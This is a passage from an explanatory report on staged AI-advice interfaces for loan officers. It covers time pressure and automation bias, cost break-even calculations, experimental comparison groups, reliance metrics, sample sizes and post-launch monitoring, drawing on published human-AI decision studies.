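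People in a hurry rely more on what the screen shows them. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which people online prescribed medicines to sick aliens by following written rules. In the second, with 316 people, some saw the AI's advice from the start and others gave their own answer before seeing it. Some people in each group also had a timer on the screen. The AI's poor suggestions were either wrong or second best, and a second-best answer earned half a point.

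| | Average score | Time per puzzle | Poor suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, advice from the start | 77% | 76 seconds | 41% |
| No timer, own answer first | 79% | 79 seconds | 36% |
| Timer, advice from the start | 74% | 41 seconds | 59% |
| Timer, own answer first | 76% | 55 seconds | 44% |

Without a timer, the order made no significant difference. With one, people who answered first followed significantly fewer poor suggestions but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, and their scores were slightly but not significantly higher. In the first experiment, people who had worked with timers kept up their faster pace after the timers were removed. If a bank hurries its officers through one busy month, they may likewise continue to rush afterwards.

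Newer work with specialists also finds more reliance under pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each session had a time limit. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of cases it led experts to abandon a correct estimate. Time limits made the resulting errors larger but no more frequent. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

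In emergencies, people may decide before a late stage appears. Mastrianni and colleagues asked 35 doctors and other trauma staff to decide whether injured children in simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. One version of the display showed a recommendation after a spoken description of the patient ended. For 134 of 408 decisions (33%), participants had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared.

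When participants did see the late recommendation, it rarely changed their minds, so it corrected few mistakes but also did little harm. Participants who had first answered wrongly switched after seeing a correct recommendation in 15 of 66 cases, and those who had first answered correctly switched after seeing a wrong one in 2 of 31.

The odds of a correct decision were still 1.8 times as high with this version as with no AI, and participants took no longer. The recommendation probably doesn't explain all of this improvement. When participants chose their final answer before it appeared, they were right 64% of the time. The figure for the same period was 55% with a display that only summarised the patient's condition, even though the two screens were identical up to that point.

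None of these experiments followed people for months, so they can't show how quickly a gate loses its effect. The break-even rule can at least show how far the effect can fall before staging stops being worthwhile. An officer who handles forty applications on each of 220 working days sees 8,800 a year. At 77.5 seconds each, staging takes her 189 hours and costs about £22,700, so it must prevent about 23 errors worth £1,000 each to break even. If a gate prevents errors at a rate of 40 a year in its first month but only 15 a year once she is used to it, it stops being worthwhile unless she also gets through it faster.

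### Staging only some cases

A designer can reduce the burden of staged disclosure by reserving the full sequence for cases where it is most likely to help. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) argues for compulsory friction (deliberate obstacles to a quick answer) in high-stakes work, but none in low-stakes or extremely urgent work. *When Direct Manipulation Becomes a Guess* (2026) proposes more friction when the model is uncertain, the consequences are serious or the action is hard to reverse. Neither paper tests its proposal. A lighter version in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) always shows the prediction and adds a yellow flag when the model is uncertain.

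The bank can calculate where to draw the line on uncertainty. Suppose a gate again costs 5 points of agreement and adds 15 points of error recovery, and let *p* be the probability that the model's output is right. The expected saving per case is:

£1,000 × [(1 − *p*) × 0.15 − *p* × 0.05]

The gate's expected saving exceeds the £2.58 cost of the officer's time only when *p* is below about 74%. Before counting that time, the gate saves an expected £26 for the carpenter, whose label has a confidence score of 62%, and loses an expected £44 for an applicant whose label has a score of 97%. If only ten of the forty daily applications fall below 74% and only those are staged, staging takes 13 minutes a day instead of 52.

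The calculation assumes that the gate works equally well at every level of confidence and that the model is well calibrated. Cohen and colleagues showed how much calibration can matter. In the visual puzzles, they calculated that accepting the AI's answer whenever its top probability was clearly ahead of the next, and keeping the student's answer otherwise, would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, although nobody worked under that rule. On the law-school questions, the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so a rule based on uncertainty would have missed many of its mistakes.

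Choosing cases by cost avoids that problem, but in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people tended to follow the AI's wrong recommendations more often when the stakes were higher, even though they took longer to decide. Spending extra time on a large loan therefore doesn't guarantee a better decision, and the stages have to give the officer information she can use to check the score.

The bank could also choose the display for each officer. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who followed many poor suggestions in the first ten minutes usually kept doing so in the next ten. Under time pressure, these people scored 70% on hard puzzles when they answered before seeing the advice and 55% when they saw it from the start. Others scored about the same either way and were usually faster when they saw the advice from the start. This analysis was exploratory, so it supports running a trial rather than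 setting a rule.

Withholding some outputs is a riskier way to save time. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that hiding potentially harmful predictions from clinicians reduced the damage from automation bias but led them to miss more conditions. Swaroop and colleagues also found that people without a timer followed more of the AI's poor suggestions when they saw its advice on only some puzzles. Selective staging avoids the extra misses that come from hiding predictions, because the officer always sees the score.

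If only disputed cases are staged, the officer has to answer before she sees the score, since the system can't otherwise detect that she disagrees. That first answer can be quick. If it takes five seconds on each of forty applications a day, and ten of them lead to disagreements that add 77.5 seconds each, the total is about 16 minutes a day.

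## Testing whether a staged interface works

Suppose some of the bank's officers make fewer errors with the four-stage sequence than colleagues who use the old screen. The stages may not be the reason. Staging usually changes the order of the information, the pace at which it appears, the total time officers spend and the number of judgements they record. Any of these could explain the improvement, and some are easier to provide than others. If the extra time made the difference, a short delay on a single screen would work as well as four stages.

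### Why a better result is hard to interpret

*From Text to Trust* (2025) compared showing information one piece at a time with showing it all at once. Participants predicted people's incomes, or whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from a predictive model. The language model GPT-4 had written a comment on how each fact about the person might support the model's prediction. One group saw no comments, another saw them all together, and a third saw them one at a time. Neither accuracy nor reliance differed significantly between the groups.

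The third group's task differed in more than its pacing. Its members had to mark whether they agreed with each comment, saw the comments in random order, and could stop after the first few. If this group had done better, either the pacing or the marking could have been responsible. The actual result is just as ambiguous, because a loss from skipping some comments could have cancelled out a benefit from thinking about the others.

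Recording a judgement can itself affect performance. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, describe an experiment in which people who rated their confidence after each reasoning puzzle solved more puzzles than people who gave no ratings. In a second experiment, with older adults, giving ratings improved performance for people who were confident in their reasoning and worsened it for those who weren't. Other studies found no effect, and *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* suggests that the effect is smaller and less reliable in simple visual tasks, which are less like a loan decision than the puzzles are.

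The way an answer appears on screen also affects people's opinion of it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. For repeated prompts, the site randomly showed either a new answer, which appeared gradually, or a stored one, which appeared at once. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once, and voters called it incorrect more often in the second case. Answers that appeared more slowly than usual gained no detectable advantage. Visitors were voting on chatbots, not deciding cases, but the results suggest that officers could rate a staged interface more highly simply because its content appears gradually.

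### Comparison groups that separate the causes

Each group below differs from the staged group in a way that helps to isolate one cause.

| Comparison group | What officers see and do | What a difference from the staged group would show |
|---|---|---|
| Old screen | The display they use now | Whether the new interface as a whole changes decisions |
| Same content at once | All the information on one screen, with the decision buttons locked for the stages' combined minimum time | Whether staging adds anything to the content and the minimum time |
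| First answer, then everything | The application and a recorded judgement, then all the model information together | Whether splitting up the model information adds anything to answering first |
| Same stages, no first answer | A delay in place of the recorded judgement | Whether recording a judgement matters |
| Same stages, another order | The model's record before the score instead of after it | Whether the order matters |

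If each of the four stages lasts at least ten seconds, the single screen should stay locked for 40 seconds. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) used a similar control when they asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Four groups got different amounts of AI advice, but everyone had to spend at least 20 seconds on each car. Groups can still spend different amounts of time above the minimum, so the bank should also report how long each group took.

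In their meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues tested waiting and answering in separate groups to distinguish their effects. A bank can also test a stage by removing it and leaving everything else unchanged. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. The same subtraction works for a calibration plot or a table of error rates.

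Few banks could fill all these groups. If a bank can fill only three, the most useful are the old screen, a single screen showing all the staged content at once, and the staged interface. Comparison with the old screen shows whether a change is worthwhile, and comparison with the single screen shows whether the change has to include stages. If the single screen works as well as the staged interface, the bank can use it and avoid the cost of building and maintaining a sequence.

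The bank should randomly assign each officer to either the staged interface or the old one, rather than have officers switch between them. An officer who has learned from the staged interface that 80 of 230 "high risk" applicants repaid will remember this when she returns to the old one. The participants should be real loan officers. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, and 20 of them used laypeople. The best test cases are past applications with known outcomes.

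### What to measure

The first measures should be error recovery and agreement with correct outputs. Both depend only on the final answer, so the bank can calculate them for every display. Measuring how often people change their minds also requires a first answer, which a single screen doesn't collect. Asking for one would turn that screen into a two-stage interface.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes how to avoid this problem by using a group with no AI. Suppose 40% of officers without the model would grant a certain loan, but only 10% of officers who see the label "high risk" from the start would. Out of every 100 officers, 40 would have disagreed with the label, and seeing it changed the decisions of 30 of them, so the estimated acceptance rate is 75%. The bank can average these rates separately for correct and incorrect labels. The method estimates how a group responds, but it can't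 identify which officers changed their minds.

Timing should start at the same point in every group. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations appeared word by word, and the clock started only after the last word appeared. This is reasonable for measuring how long people take to respond, but it leaves out the time they spend reading as the text appears. A bank that wants to know how much time staging adds should start the clock when the application opens. It can measure workload with a short questionnaire after each block of cases, since questions after every case would add another task.

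To check whether officers' confidence is calibrated, the bank has to collect it as a percentage, because a phrase like "fairly sure" can't be compared with the share of answers that are right. An officer who is 85% sure on average but right 75% of the time is overconfident by ten percentage points. The bank should also look separately at her confidence in her wrong answers, because if the interface makes her less certain about these, she has a reason to ask a colleague.

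After the last case, each officer should write down which applicants the model is most likely to get wrong. If officers fail to name the self-employed after seeing the relevant figures forty times, the display isn't conveying the model's main weakness. But knowing a weakness doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Why not both?* (2025), people predicted salaries with increasing amounts of information about the model, then took a nine-question test about it. Explanations improved their understanding of the model, but showing its uncertainty was enough to make their predictions more accurate.

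### Two displays with the same accuracy

Accuracy alone can hide a large change in the kinds of errors people make. The formula from the break-even calculations makes this visible:

accuracy = *p* × agreement + (1 − *p*) × recovery

Here *p* is the model's accuracy. Suppose it is 0.8. Officers with a simple display have 95% agreement and 20% recovery, and officers with a staged display have 88% and 45%:

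- Simple display: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 80.0%
- Staged display: 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 79.4%

| Per 100 cases | Simple display | Staged display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 76 | 70.4 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 4 | 9.6 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong outputs left uncorrected | 16 | 11 |

With the staged display, officers leave five fewer model errors uncorrected per 100 cases but reject 5.6 more correct outputs. Ignoring staff time, the staged display is therefore cheaper if an uncorrected error costs more than 1.12 times as much as a rejected correct output (5.6 ÷ 5). If a rejected correct output costs £1,000 and staging adds £2.58 of staff time per case, the staged display is cheaper only if an uncorrected error costs more than about £1,172.

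A bank also needs to know which labels the officers overturned. In the earlier example, a missed default costs £10,000 and a wrongful refusal costs £1,000. If staging makes officers warier of "low risk" labels, the five extra corrections prevent £50,000 of defaults, and the 5.6 extra rejections of correct labels turn away good borrowers at a cost of £5,600. If it makes them more lenient about "high risk" labels, the corrections save £5,000 and the rejections cost £56,000 in defaults. Agreement, recovery and accuracy are the same in both cases, so the bank should report agreement and recovery separately for each label.

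Mishra and colleagues' results show how accuracy can rise even if people get no better at spotting errors. The AI was right about 75% of the cars. One group saw only its overall verdict, while another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation of each.

| | Overall verdict only | All verdicts, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct outputs | 67.8% | 77.4% |
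| Error recovery | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose by five points because people accepted more of the AI's advice, most of which was right. Both groups were still less accurate than the AI alone. The fall in error recovery could be due to chance, but the fuller display showed no sign of helping people catch mistakes. With the plain display, people accepted 68% of correct verdicts and 56% of wrong ones, a gap of 12 points. With the fuller display, the gap was 13 points.

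In the invented loan figures, this gap widens from 15 points (95% and 80%) to 33 points (88% and 55%), so the officers have got much better at telling good outputs from bad ones, even though their accuracy has fallen slightly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes losses caused by following advice too often or too rarely from losses caused by failing to tell cases apart. Officers who can't tell cases apart need better information, but those who can and still reject too many correct outputs may only need to know how often they do so.

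### Why satisfaction and proxy tasks can mislead

Asking officers which display they prefer is quicker than measuring their decisions. Another shortcut is to replace the real task with an easier one, called a proxy task, such as predicting the model's output. Buçinca and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested both shortcuts with a simulated AI that judged whether a meal's fat content exceeded a given level. It explained its judgement by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

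In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's judgement from its explanation. They were equally accurate whether the explanation showed similar meals or listed ingredients, and 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals. In the real task, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Of those who saw explanations, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients. But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, people gave the right answer 48% of the time with lists of ingredients and 63% of the time with similar meals. A designer who relied on the preferences from the real task would have chosen the explanation that made errors harder to catch.

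In the proxy task, people preferred the better explanation but were equally accurate with both. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the two tasks gave different results because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's judgement but can ignore it when making a real decision. For the same reason, officers who pass a quiz about the SHAP values may not use them when they decide on a loan.

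Interviews can distort behaviour too. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. Talking may have made them study the explanations more closely. Similarly, Double and Birney report from a meta-analysis of 94 studies that saying one's thoughts aloud generally had no effect on performance, but having to explain them improved it. A bank can use such sessions to find confusing labels, but it shouldn't use them to estimate how officers will decide when they work alone.

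Later studies mostly support this caution. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), explanations that people could act on improved their scores but not the ratings they gave. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), a study with 100 participants, concludes that self-reports give weak or misleading information about whether an explanation works. However, the most effective explanation in that study also received the highest ratings.

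The closest evidence to a bank's situation comes from fraud detection. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, review 3,735 cases with no explanation or with one of eight versions of Shapley values, the method behind SHAP. No version made them more accurate, but explanations made them more confident. Measures calculated without users, such as how few features an explanation highlights, didn't predict how clear or useful people found it. A bank that chose its explanation stage by users' confidence or by these measures could therefore add reading time without improving decisions.

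### How many people a test needs

A common rule for comparing two equal groups is:

people in each group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

Each group needs about 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² people, where the standard deviation measures how much individual results vary and the difference is the smallest one the test should detect. This gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true difference is that large. In the car study, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was 11.5 percentage points. To detect a difference of three points, a bank would need 16 × (11.5 ÷ 3)², or about 235 people in each group.

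With 30 people in each group, the same rule gives a detectable difference of about 8.4 points. *From Text to Trust* had between 40 and 61 people in each group. If their accuracy varied as much as in the car study, the income-task comparison between showing comments together and showing them one at a time could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more. The DashAI comparison had ten people in each group and was even less sensitive.

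A non-significant result from a few dozen people doesn't show that two displays are equally good. Suppose a group of 30 officers using a staged display scores two points higher than a group of 30 using a single screen. The difference isn't significant, and the 90% confidence interval runs from three points worse to seven points better, so the data are consistent with a small loss, no effect or a large gain.

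Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend an equivalence test for such cases. The bank decides what difference would be too small to matter, say three points in either direction, and justifies that choice. It can call the displays equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −3 and +3. If the true difference were zero, the bank would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, provides a spreadsheet for planning the sample size.

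Most banks don't have 500 loan officers to test. They can reduce the variation in scores by giving each officer more cases, because a score based on 16 cases depends heavily on luck. However, if 30 officers judge 100 cases each, the 3,000 judgments aren't independent, since one careless officer affects a hundred of them. The analysis has to account for differences between officers.

It also helps to measure the rates that staging is most likely to change. In the invented loan figures, detecting the 0.6-point difference in accuracy would take thousands of people, but a few dozen might be enough to detect the 25-point difference in error recovery. The test can include extra wrong outputs to measure recovery more precisely, and the bank can then use the model's real accuracy for *p* in the formula. The share of wrong outputs should stay believable, because officers who notice that the model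 is wrong half the time will trust it less than they would at work.

### What to watch after launch

A successful test shows how officers behave while the interface is new and they know someone is studying it. After launch, the bank should look for four warning signs in its records, though each can have a harmless explanation.

| Warning sign | Possible harmless explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
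| Stage times fall to a few seconds | Officers know the layout, or the score confirms a firm view | Times on cases where the score contradicts the first answer |
| Provisional judgements never change | The first answers were right | How often officers keep wrong first answers after a correct score |
| The same reason appears in many files | The applications are similar | Whether the reason fits the facts in a random sample of files |
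| Confidence rises but accuracy doesn't | Officers were too unsure at first | Confidence in right and wrong answers separately |

Short response times are easy to misread. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people gave an estimate, saw an AI recommendation and could then move a slider to revise. When the AI confirmed a view they already held firmly and they left the slider alone, they spent a median of two seconds on this step. Longer times were associated with larger revisions, but this doesn't prove that slowing people down makes them reconsider, since moving the slider takes time too. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, the quickest final choices were at least as accurate as the slowest. A two-second response is no cause for concern when the score agrees with the officer, but if she responds that quickly to every score that contradicts her, this suggests she has stopped considering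 the scores.

The bank should check whether an officer's first answers vary with the facts of the application, as well as whether they change after the officer sees the score. An officer who enters "grant" for everyone and then follows the score will change many answers without thinking independently.

Accuracy is the hardest thing to monitor, because outcomes arrive late or, for refused applicants, never. The bank can measure it by adding past applications with known outcomes to the officers' queues, provided it tells the officers beforehand and makes sure that no decision reaches a former applicant. If 20 officers each receive two such cases a week, the bank will have 400 decisions to check after ten weeks. If the model was wrong on half of them, an error recovery of 45% would have a margin of error of about seven points, or somewhat more after adjusting for differences between officers.

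The bank should also keep a small, randomly chosen group of officers on the single screen after launch. If error recovery falls in both groups, the cause is probably something both groups share, such as a heavier workload or a change in the model. If it falls only in the staged group, officers have probably begun to treat the gates as routine, and the bank can change the gates or return to the single screen.
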